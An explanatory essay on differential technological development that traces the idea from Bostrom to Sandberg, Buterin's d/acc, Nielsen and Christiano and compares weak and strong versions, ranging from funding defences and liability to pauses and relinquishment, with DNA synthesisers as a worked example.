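# How strongly to pursue differential technological development: the debate and the evidence

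## The idea and the question of how far to take it

Differential technological development (DTD) is the proposal to speed up technologies that lower the risk of catastrophe relative to technologies that raise it. A government that follows it might pay for vaccines against engineered pathogens, discourage research that makes pathogens spread more easily, or both. The idea is popular in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good. It appeals most to those in the movement who give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In June 2021 Peter Hartree commented on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that DTD "seems right in theory" but that the work of applying it had hardly begun. He wrote that the stories about which fields to speed up and which to slow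 down were speculative, so anyone who acted on them would be gambling at very high stakes. He also struggled to think of any public discussion of how "strong" a version of DTD to aim for, and asked readers for pointers.

Writers on DTD still share no scale of strength. Part of the reason lies in how the idea began.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of the ways humanity could come to ruin. Bostrom was pessimistic about bans. If a technology has large commercial potential, many independent states have a reason to develop it and nobody can watch them all closely, so someone will probably break a ban. Technologies that need rare materials or large factories are easier to police. Bostrom thought an imperfect ban was good enough for some hazards, such as ozone-destroying chemicals,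 but not for a destructive nanobot, a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity.

On this view, people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while bringing beneficial ones into use sooner, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, that meant deploying defences before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it came from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case he welcomed it for the lead it gave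 them over potential enemies.

In 2002 Bostrom, who later became known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, recommended that superintelligence come early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once it existed it could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. The argument assumes that both technologies are dangerous and will arrive, so the only choice is which comes first.

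Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the wording of the principle that people now usually quote. The principle is to "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and to accelerate beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. Bostrom credits this to the 2002 paper, although the earlier definition was about implementation rather than development and left out risks from nature. In 2019 he also widened the principle to cover technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it.

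The sentence Bostrom put just before the principle is more useful for deciding how strongly to pursue it. It describes the aim as slowing progress towards risk-increasing technologies *relative to* progress in protective ones, so only the relative pace matters. Suppose a dangerous technique is eight years away and its countermeasure ten, which leaves two years without protection. Funders could bring the countermeasure forward by two years, regulators could delay the technique by two years, or each could close half the gap. These options satisfy the principle equally well, but they differ greatly in who bears the burden and which benefits arrive late.

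Bostrom ruled out stopping technological development altogether. He argued that this would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. In 2019, he advised researchers not to work on bioweapons or on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He said they should think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, but should go ahead with tools that track disease outbreaks or detect covert weapons programmes.

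### The technology completion conjecture

An obvious objection is that differential technological development cannot work, because somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated this idea precisely as the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

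The argument is that withholding money from one line of research only changes when a capability arrives. Other fields keep improving instruments and general understanding, until either somebody reaches the same capability by another route or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be too hard to reach however long people try, or people might never develop a technology within their reach, even while research continues elsewhere.

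Scientists who face funding cuts often appeal to something like the conjecture: blocking research is futile, since others will do it. Bostrom answered them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the EA Forum, quotes at length. He noticed that researchers almost never use the argument against an *increase* in their funding, though it would apply just as well. More importantly, the conjecture leaves open when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and all of these affect how much harm it does. (Some later writers date DTD to this book. The 2002 paper already had both the name and the definition.)

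Bostrom also saw a defensible reason for the double standard, one that poses a problem for anyone who hopes to apply DTD in one country. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country, and a larger harm to everybody else. If others will develop it regardless, a country that abstains gives up the benefit without preventing the harm, so even a fairly altruistic government might develop it.

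Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, finds further support for the conjecture in the "unilateralist's curse". Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, considers actions that any one agent can take alone and whose effects are global, such as releasing a new organism. Even well-meaning agents sometimes misjudge such an action, and with enough of them somebody will go ahead by mistake. If each of *n* independent agents has a probability *p* of wrongly proceeding, the probability that at least one does so is

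$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of going ahead with a project, the chance that at least one will is 40 percent with ten agents and 92 percent with fifty. The same arithmetic favours protective projects, because a vaccine programme can start as soon as one funder sees its value, whereas restraint works only if everybody holds back. The accelerating half of DTD is therefore more feasible than the restraining half, though a protective project that is easy to start may still finish too late.

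Sandberg uses alternative histories to illustrate why the order of technologies matters. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements off the planet by the time it could destroy itself. These examples illustrate the point well, but they are rather poor evidence that anyone could have arranged a different order, because nobody planning voyages in the fifteenth century knew that they needed a vaccine.

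How much of the conjecture a person believes should affect how strong a version of DTD they want. Someone who accepts it should make sacrifices for delay only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as engineers building countermeasures or institutions getting better at handling the danger. Someone who doubts it can hope that refusing to develop a technology will keep it out of the world for good, which could justify much greater sacrifices. Changing the order in which technologies arrive also cannot remove every danger. If attackers keep the advantage even when the technology on both sides is fully mature, DTD can only delay the danger, as Bostrom conceded in 2019.

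### Four kinds of technology and two conditions

"Dangerous" and "beneficial" are blunt labels. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, a preprint that Sandberg co-wrote, sort technologies by how they act on one another:

- A *risk-increasing technology* harms society, either insidiously or by making a catastrophe possible. Coal-fired power is an insidious case.
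- A *safety technology* modifies a risk-increasing technology so that it does less harm, as locks do on nuclear weapons.
- A *defensive technology* reduces the harm without changing the risky technology at all. A vaccine against an engineered pathogen leaves the pathogen as it was.
- A *substitute technology* gives similar benefits with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

Real technologies do not always stay in one category, and people dispute where particular ones belong. The scheme still improves on Bostrom's pair because it shows several ways to protect people from an existing technology. It also gives a reason to care about timing within a single project. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with code-operated locks in the 1960s, but the military resented them. According to Sandberg, installation lagged for many years, and the codes may have been deliberately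 set to all zeros. He concludes that safety technologies often achieve little when added late.

The authors changed how much they claimed for DTD as they revised the paper. The original abstract of October 2022 proposed DTD as a "responsible innovation principle", under which it may be beneficial to delay risk-increasing technologies. By December 2023 they had revised the abstract to call DTD "one lens" for generating policy options, and to warn explicitly that it could not replace broader governance of innovation. But they also expanded what DTD might recommend, from "delay" to "delay or halt". In July 2024 the paper was published in the journal *Science and Public Policy* as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), which kept the four categories but dropped "differential" from the title.

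The authors set two conditions for using the idea in practice, under either name. Somebody must be able to anticipate a technology's impacts, or at least identify them once they appear, and somebody must be able to change when the technology arrives relative to others. They make the modest finding that both are "sometimes viable".

Sandberg's examples show that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change when it arrives. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built a bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But Soviet military censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers then used a translation in their stealth bomber project. The Manhattan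 Project probably brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade or more, but it took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in the middle of an arms race. Sandberg prefers solar power as a model, since people supported it for decades explicitly as a substitute for fossil fuels. The price of a solar module fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped.

### Differential progress and differential intellectual progress

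Two broader terms often appear alongside DTD. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing about the risks of advanced AI, argued that a good outcome would also depend on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, which are not really technologies. They recommended *differential intellectual progress*, which prioritizes risk-reducing intellectual work of all kinds over risk-increasing work. Brian Tomasik took up the term in the Foundational Research Institute's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, and tentatively suggested advancing the social sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to technology as a whole. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, proposes using the still broader term *differential progress* for any lasting change that affects risk, including political changes such as the spread of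 democracy. In that scheme, DTD is part of differential intellectual progress, which is part of differential progress.

### One principle, many policies

The same post notes that slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve the lives of people now alive counts as differential progress, but may be a bad idea. People who endorse DTD in general terms tend to skip this point. Agreeing with the principle means agreeing on a direction, and the dispute is over how far to go. The strength of a version of DTD is how much it would divert, delay or forbid for the sake of safety. Two people who endorse DTD can differ so widely on this that they disagree about almost every policy.

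Supporters of DTD could disagree about experiments in which virologists make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible in order to study it. One supporter would pay for universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens and let the experiments continue under good containment, which is close to what Sandberg suggests. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a programme called d/acc around accelerating defences. A second supporter would make the virologists wait until the vaccines exist. A third would ban the experiments everywhere, and would then need a plan for any country that refused to comply.

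Bostrom proposed such a plan in 2002, for a worse case. Just before defining DTD, he imagined that a leading laboratory had built a general assembler, a machine that can make almost any object atom by atom, at a time when destructive nanobots were much easier to build than defences against them. Other laboratories would soon have assemblers too. He wrote that regulation would have to restrict the use of assemblers effectively until reliable countermeasures were in place, but would not have to ban them. States that declined to join would face pressure and, if persuasion failed, force, up to a preemptive strike on a country that had attacked nobody. Like the vaccine funding he recommended a page later, the plan was meant to have defences ready before an attack. Choosing between funding defences and forcibly restricting a technology requires judging how large the risk is and how much a delay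 is worth, and the definition of DTD does not settle either question.

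## Versions of the idea, from weak to strong

"Strong" can mean at least four things in this debate, and a policy may be strong in one respect and weak in another:

- how much research effort it moves towards protective work
- what it does to the risky technology, which a government can leave alone, tax, delay or ban
- who bears the burden of proof: critics, who must show that a technology is dangerous before anyone restricts it, or developers, who must show that it is safe before they go ahead
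- whom it binds, from a few willing funders to every country

A policy can be strong in some ways and weak in others. A government that spent a hundred billion dollars on vaccines and let risky virology continue would redirect a great deal of effort without restricting anybody. If a university banned the same experiments on its own campus, it would be using the strictest possible restriction, but with almost no effect on the world. Bostrom's plan for the general assembler stopped short of a ban, but it applied to every country, by force if necessary.

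The order below mostly follows how severely each version of DTD would restrict the risky technology. It comes from comparing texts by writers on DTD, who do not rank the versions this way themselves. Ranking the versions by public spending would give a different order, since a ban can cost a government very little.

### Safety as one goal of progress

In the weakest version, people who want technological progress need only include safety among their goals. Nobody has to slow down or move funding from one field to another. Jason Crawford, a leading writer in progress studies (a movement that studies the causes of technological and economic progress in order to promote it), holds a view close to this.

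This version of the idea has some historical support. Buterin observed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but that this takes deliberate effort. The ozone layer, for instance, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. So even this version of the idea has some content, because it denies that markets will take care of safety on their own.

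Markets take care of some safety problems. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes a "safety loop" that works well when customers bear a danger themselves and can see it. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. The loop works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Refrigerator manufacturers replaced ammonia, which could hurt people in the kitchen, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for them but damaged the ozone layer, and it took a treaty to deal with that damage.

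In all these cases, people survived the damage and could repair it. They might not get that chance after an engineered pandemic, and most of its victims would never have been customers of the laboratory that caused it. The weakest version therefore suits harms that a society can recover from, which are not the kind that most advocates of DTD are worried about.

### Speeding up protective technology only

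A somewhat stronger version moves money into protective technology and still leaves the risky kind alone. Sandberg prefers this version. He says slowing things down can be important, but he thinks speeding up deserves more study.

His main reason, which Bostrom also gave, is that bans tend to fail when small groups can develop a technology cheaply and in secret. Sandberg concludes from past attempts that a ban can also hold where few people want the technology or where a single authority decides.

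He also thinks it is easier to win support for acceleration. Researchers resist threats to their field's funding but are excited by a new fund, and academics follow money readily, "perhaps too readily". People who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance often agree about what would make it safer. These advantages shrink when the budget is fixed. If new money for vaccines comes out of another department's grants, that department will fight it like any other cut, and Sandberg concedes that DTD fails where people see the situation as zero-sum.

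The unilateralist's curse also favours this version, since one willing funder is enough to start a protective project. If ten foundations judge independently and each has a 20 percent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 89 percent. The figure would be lower if they copied one another's judgements. Sandberg therefore values having many different evaluators. However, one mistaken funder is also enough to start a dangerous project that looks protective, so having many funders helps only if they are fairly good at telling protective technologies from dangerous ones.

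Sandberg borrows three conditions for success from research on technological fixes. The protective technology should act directly on the cause of the harm, people should be able to agree on whether it worked, and it should improve on an existing technical core. Encryption that resists quantum computers fits these conditions well. Engineers know that a large quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption now in use, and they can replace that encryption before anyone builds one, without asking physicists to stop their work. General-purpose technologies fit badly because their effects are indirect and mixed.

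### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin set out the best-known programme for speeding up defences in November 2023. He was replying in part to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. He sympathised with much of it. He called the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high", and he was uneasy about slowing a single sector, since sectors depend on one another. But he objected that the profit motive alone would not lead technology in the right direction.

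The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin divides defences into four fields. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains fail. Biological defence includes air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local facilities could make within a month of an outbreak. Cyber defence covers cryptography and secure devices. What he calls info-defence covers tools that help people judge claims, such as the Community Notes feature on X, which shows corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, already pays for work on air quality, vaccines and testing, and requires the results to be open source.

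Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defence. He argues that Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then keep the power permanently. This concern rules out some policies that other supporters of DTD might accept, such as universal surveillance, which could well prevent catastrophes but would put everybody at the mercy of whoever ran it.

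Buterin also ran polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one body with a ten-year lead. The majority chose delay in all nine polls, which named various companies, governments and international bodies as the monopolist. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out a selection effect, since people who follow the co-founder of a decentralised currency network tend to dislike central control. The polls are still awkward for a programme of acceleration, because they suggest that its natural audience minds a slowdown less than a monopoly. Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than a licensing scheme. He also wrote that society should discourage technologies that favour attack, but did not say how.

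### Liability for the risky side

That omission drew the criticism that Buterin (2025) found most compelling, and he answered it that January in his essay *d/acc*. Critics from the AI safety community argued that his plan would be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that, in which case "we also have to slow down the bad". Buterin admitted that his first essay's only proposals for slowing down the bad were vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

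The criticism applies well beyond AI. If a dangerous technique would arrive two years before its countermeasure, money may be enough to close the gap. But if the technique is three years away and the countermeasure will take at least ten years however much is spent, only delaying the technique will close it. A person's view of how strong DTD should be therefore depends partly on their forecast of when each will arrive and how much money can speed up the countermeasure.

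Buterin asked himself what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He was wary of rules that fit only current technology. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but by the end of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from regulation.

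Buterin's first answer was liability, which lets victims sue for the damage. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI system does. A user who may have to pay for an accident will want a tool that responds to instructions, and developers will want to sell one. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers. He also suggested making equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm. Laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to secure their systems regardless of who built the attacking AI, so the rule would speed up defence as well as penalise risk.

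Liability forbids nothing and does not require a regulator to predict which technology will be dangerous. But it deters a company only up to the value of its assets. A pandemic could cost far more than that, and the worst catastrophes would leave no courts to enforce liability. Buterin acknowledges that liability does not reach militaries or others who are above the law. Nielsen raises the possibility of safety taxes, which would charge developers before any harm occurs, although someone would have to estimate the risk to set the rate.

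### A standby power to pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

In Buterin's sketch, makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would fit it with a trusted chip, and the hardware would run only if the chip received three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would serve every device, so nobody could keep one company's machines running while the rest stopped. Buterin values this because it makes quiet exemptions for armies difficult. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops. It would place little burden on developers until an emergency, and he preferred it to export controls because it would bind every country on the same terms.

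All three bodies must sign, so any one of them can stop the world's AI hardware by mistake or for political gain, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is about 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would make false stops rarer, but it would also make justified stops harder.

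Buterin calls liability and the pause button "temporary stopgaps". He estimates that a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer did five years earlier, so a pause is useful only if people build defences while it lasts. He believes a year of wartime effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, but he gives no evidence for that figure.

The essay only partly changed Buterin's position. He favoured having the power to pause but did not recommend using it, and he still thought that strategies of slowing down "cannot work forever", although he counted nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. He took the same view after the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, replying that policymakers should build the 90-to-99-percent pause button rather than slow AI down now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie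 Sanders' Call* (2025).

His latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), opposes a different way of combining speed with restraint. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended "plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety race as far ahead of the others as they can, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Plan C has a precedent in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which welcomed even neutral advances when "responsible" countries made them. Buterin objects that almost everyone in a conflict believes they are the responsible party. Racing works equally well for good and bad competitors, so if everyone followed the plan, the result would be a race. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists his alternatives as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

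### Delaying or halting named technologies

None of the versions so far requires anyone to delay a technology, except in an emergency. A stronger version is to delay particular technologies in ordinary times too, which Bostrom's definition already allows.

Nielsen thinks that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also finds it plausible that opposition to nuclear power, without any legal ban, stopped or considerably delayed some types of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. If so, public sentiment can change a technology's commercial potential, which is less fixed than Bostrom assumed. Nielsen leaves open whether stopping or delaying those nuclear technologies was good for humanity.

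Bostrom was mainly worried about devices that could end humanity if a ban on them failed even once. An imperfect ban can still delay that failure. If it cuts the chance that somebody builds such a device from 2 percent a year to half a percent, the average wait rises from 50 years to 200.

The delay may end on a fixed date, whether or not anything has become safer by then, or when a condition is met, such as the existence of a working vaccine. A condition of this kind makes the restraining half of DTD depend on the accelerating half. It also moves the burden of proof onto those who want to proceed, and it can turn into a permanent ban if nobody funds the vaccine. Proposals for AI in 2026 include both kinds of delay. The AI Futures Project, a research group, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researcher Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's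 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and decide how to resume based on how negotiations with China went.

### Absolute priority and relinquishment

Nielsen comes closer than most writers to asking how strongly society should prioritize DTD. He describes the task as aligning a liberal society "so it strongly prioritizes DTD, while preserving liberal values". He calls this a weak statement because it leaves open exactly how strong the priority should be. He also toyed with the idea of a society that "absolutely prioritizes" DTD, or enforces it.

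A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Let *B* be the expected benefit of a technology, *R* the probability of catastrophe that it adds, and *λ* the weight that a society gives to catastrophe. The society goes ahead when

$$B>\lambda R$$

"Strongly" means that *λ* is large, without saying how large, so two people could accept Nielsen's wording and still differ by a factor of a thousand on the value of *λ*. "Absolutely" makes *λ* infinite, which rules out any technology that adds even slightly to the risk of catastrophe, whatever its benefits, and justifies any technology that reduces the risk, whatever its drawbacks.

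Nielsen thought that giving safety absolute priority should in principle leave room for a lot of experiment, but he suspected that in practice it would lead to "a culture which absolutely prioritizes safety, to its own long-run detriment". He does not explain how, but Buterin's complaint about medical regulation suggests one way. Buterin wrote that twenty deaths in an experiment count as a tragedy, while 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment count as a statistic. An official who will be blamed for deaths in experiments but not for deaths from delay has a reason to demand a little more proof each time.

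Rich societies may already have gone some way in this direction. Nielsen notes that until about 1970, companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs with little oversight. Regulation has since become much more demanding, while productivity growth has slowed. He suggests that caution may have contributed to the slowdown, as may the fact, emphasised by the economist Robert Gordon, that people can invent the most important technologies only once. The timing fits both explanations, so it cannot show how much the added caution has slowed growth.

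Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, went further in a 2000 essay for *Wired*, which Sandberg cites as a call for relinquishment. Joy worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that small groups could make them with little more than the right knowledge. He concluded that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which would restrict the research itself rather than only banning the products.

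Nielsen reached a similar conclusion about "recipes for ruin": technologies that could threaten civilisation and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. If such recipes exist, he argues, d/acc is a good start but not enough, and staying ignorant of them may be the only sensible policy. But scientists cannot avoid a recipe without some idea of which research leads to it, and finding that out may reveal the recipe. A society that wants a margin of safety would have to give up whole areas of research, along with any cures they might have produced.

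### One machine under seven versions

These positions differ widely on benchtop DNA synthesisers. Researchers can order a strand of DNA from a company, which can check the sequence against a list of dangerous pathogens. Buterin noted in 2023 that the product could arrive within five days. A benchtop machine makes the strand in the researcher's own laboratory, so no outside company can check the sequence unless the maker has built a check into the machine. But the machine can also save vaccine researchers several days.

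Sandberg wants research into screening that goes beyond comparing sequences with a list, and he says benchtop machines will need innovation too. Bostrom advised people to think twice before speeding such machines up. Neither worked through the whole range of policies, and most of the entries below apply the logic of each version.

| Version | Would fund | Would require | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
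| Safety as one goal of progress | Faster and cheaper machines, with screening as one feature among many | Ordinary product safety | Nothing |
| Protective technology only | Better screening software, vaccines, outbreak detection and clean indoor air | Nothing; makers may adopt the software if they wish | Nothing |
| Liability added | The same | Users, makers and owners of hijacked machines pay for harm; machines keep records that a court can trace | Nothing in advance |
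| Standby power to pause | The same, plus secure locks for the machines | Every machine renews its authorisation each week | Nearly all benchtop synthesis, but only in an emergency |
| Delay or halt | The same, with urgency, because sales wait on the results | Makers pass an independent screening test before they sell | Sales until then, or for good |
| Absolute priority | Anything that lowers the risk, at any price | Makers prove that a machine adds no risk of catastrophe | Almost certainly the machines, and perhaps mail-order synthesis too |
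| Relinquishment | Monitoring, and medicine that does without the technology | Inspectors check laboratories in every country | Research into better ways of making DNA |

Funding alone leaves a gap, because a person who wants to make a pathogen will buy a machine without the good screening that careful laboratories choose. Liability does little to close this gap because, as Buterin wrote in 2023, somebody could release an artificial plague without anyone being able to tell who made it. Records stored in the machine would help identify the maker only if the user could not erase them.

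The standby power suits DNA synthesis less well than computing. Large data centres are few and easy to find, whereas benchtop machines would be spread across thousands of ordinary laboratories, and switching them off would not recover DNA already made. The most likely emergency is also a pandemic, when vaccine researchers would need the machines most. Relinquishment has the same problem to a greater degree, because it would remove tools that Buterin's month-long vaccine programme would probably need.

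For this machine, a delay that ends when the maker passes a screening test seems better than the next weaker or next stronger version. It closes the gap left by voluntary screening, and laboratories can keep ordering DNA by post while they wait. But it puts the burden of proof on makers, and somebody has to write a test that is neither trivial nor impossible to pass. Its effect also depends heavily on who has to follow it. If one country requires the test and its neighbours do not, honest laboratories there will wait for approved machines, while a buyer who wants to avoid screening will order one from abroad.

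## The exchange between effective altruists and progress writers

Effective altruists and progress writers have argued about the value of faster progress mostly in forum posts and comments. The argument began before progress studies had a name. In October 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posted an essay on the EA Forum disputing a view he often heard from academics, philanthropists and engineers.

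### Christiano and the end of growth

*On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014) addressed the view that more technological and economic progress must be very valuable because progress has gone with better lives for centuries. Christiano accepted this view for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. He thought society undervalued growth and found it painful to argue the other side, but he denied that the historical record tells us much about the far future.

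A past correlation is useful evidence, but once someone can explain it, the explanation is a better guide. Better technology improves the lives of people who have it and makes the next inventions easier. Faster growth therefore makes later generations better off only until growth stops, and it must stop eventually because matter and energy are finite. Once people have built nearly everything worth building, it will hardly matter how quickly earlier economies grew. Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

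But a civilisation that destroys itself never reaches that plateau. Faster progress helps people cope with danger, but Christiano thought that people create nearly all the serious dangers, so faster progress also brings them forward at almost the same rate. He concluded that differential intellectual progress was about ten times as important as progress in general, though he did not derive that figure.

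A reader objected in the comments that asteroids and supervolcanoes are a threat whether or not technology advances, and that a more advanced civilisation is more likely to survive them. The reply estimated how much faster progress would reduce this risk. Suppose natural disasters have a small probability *n* of ending civilisation each year, until technology can prevent them *T* years from now. The total risk is roughly *nT*. Reaching that point a year sooner lowers the risk to *n*(*T* − 1), so a year of extra progress reduces it by *n*, however large *T* is. The reply put *n* below 0.01 percent, so moving the whole world forward by a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one in ten thousand. Preparing for asteroids and eruptions directly would be much cheaper.

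The same calculation favours speed if human-made dangers, like asteroids, add risk every year. Nuclear arsenals create a *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition. Suppose they had a 0.5 percent chance each year of ending civilisation until some invention or institution removed the danger. Reaching that point a year sooner would be worth at least fifty times as much as in the asteroid case. So Christiano's conclusion depends on most of the risk arriving with new technologies instead of building up year by year. He believed that it does, but he argued for this only briefly. Economists have since built formal models of the trade-off.

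### Daniel's growth arithmetic

In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, posted on the EA Forum on 31 May 2021, Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared progress writers with longtermists, the effective altruists who give great moral weight to the distant future. Both groups think the Industrial Revolution was enormously good for humanity. Progress writers worry that growth is petering out. Longtermists add the hydrogen bomb to the list of history's turning points, and worry more that progress will go catastrophically wrong than that it will stop.

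Daniel called the summary cartoonish, but Crawford replied two days later that it was a good one. He also linked to his own post, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021) ("XR" stands for existential risk). Hartree's question about how strong a version of DTD to aim for also appeared under Daniel's post. The only direct reply came four months later and did not specify how strong it should be.

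One commenter asked why it would matter if progress came a few hundred years sooner, given that civilisation might last for millions. Crawford answered that faster growth is not a fixed number of years gained, because a higher rate compounds. Daniel then compared 3 percent growth with 2 percent over 500 years. The number of doublings in each case is

$$\frac{500\ln 1.03}{\ln 2}\approx 21 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{500\ln 1.02}{\ln 2}\approx 14$$

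Seven extra doublings make an economy about 130 times larger. Daniel rounded this to 100 and compared it to the difference between the world of 1900 and the world today. This gain is huge if civilisation is going to end in 500 years.

If civilisation survives for much longer, growth runs into physical limits. Daniel quoted a calculation that, at current growth rates, in 1,350 years humanity would use as much power as the Sun produces, and in 2,450 years as much as all the stars in the Milky Way. Another calculation allowed for getting more value from each unit of matter. After ten thousand years of growth at the present rate, each atom within a million light years would have to support the equivalent of 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living. From then on, the resources within reach could grow only as fast as the volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light, which rises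 with the cube of time.

If the ceiling is 10<sup>30</sup> times the size of today's economy, an economy growing at 3 percent a year reaches it in about 2,340 years, and one growing at 2 percent in about 3,490. The faster economy therefore has about 1,150 more years at the ceiling. If civilisation then lasts a billion years, that is roughly a millionth of its future, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points would be worth about as much as the extra point of growth.

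Crawford found the argument interesting but did not trust anyone to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude. He suggested that value may lie in how people arrange matter, not in how much of it they have, and that even someone who refuses to care less about future people should at some point discount claims about the future because they are so uncertain. Daniel agreed that the limits might be wrong, but thought this about as unlikely as faster-than-light travel. He was also open to treating the long and short views as two negotiating parties, so that the long view does not automatically win because its numbers are larger.

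Daniel added that existential risk this century seemed so high, and so reducible, that he might well prioritize it even if he cared only about the next few hundred years. This argument is more useful than the one about atoms because it requires people to accept much less. The arithmetic also compares safety with overall growth, whereas a DTD policy usually affects a few fields. Delaying one technique in virology would reduce world growth by far less than a percentage point.

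### Cowen's seven hundred years

The economist Tyler Cowen, who defended growth in the book *Stubborn Attachments*, assumes a short future. He guessed in a talk at Stanford that advanced civilisation would last another 600 or 700 years, and later described a similar estimate as half joking and half serious. If he is right, growth has time to compound and make people far richer, but there is no billion-year future to protect.

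Cowen's estimate implies a risk per century close to the longtermists' figure, though it sounds much gloomier. If civilisation can expect another 650 years and the danger is the same every year, the chance of it ending in any given century is about 14 percent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a standard statement of the longtermist case, puts existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Cowen and the longtermists differ over what happens after that. Longtermists hope that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and can make itself safe, whereas Cowen's estimate makes sense only if the danger continues and nobody can do much about it.

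That is a strong assumption, and it settles the question in advance. If protective technology halved the annual danger, civilisation would be expected to last another 1,300 years, and for many centuries of that time people would be richer than they would ever have been otherwise. So anyone who argues from a short horizon that safety work is unimportant would first have to show that safety work fails.

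Cowen's practical advice may be less opposed to DTD than his forecast suggests. In the comments on Daniel's post, Hartree reported that Cowen agrees that society should put more resources into reducing existential risk. Cowen played the subject down in his book because others had begun to write about it. Hartree's impression was that Cowen wants most people to work on growth and a minority to work on safety, and may choose his public message accordingly.

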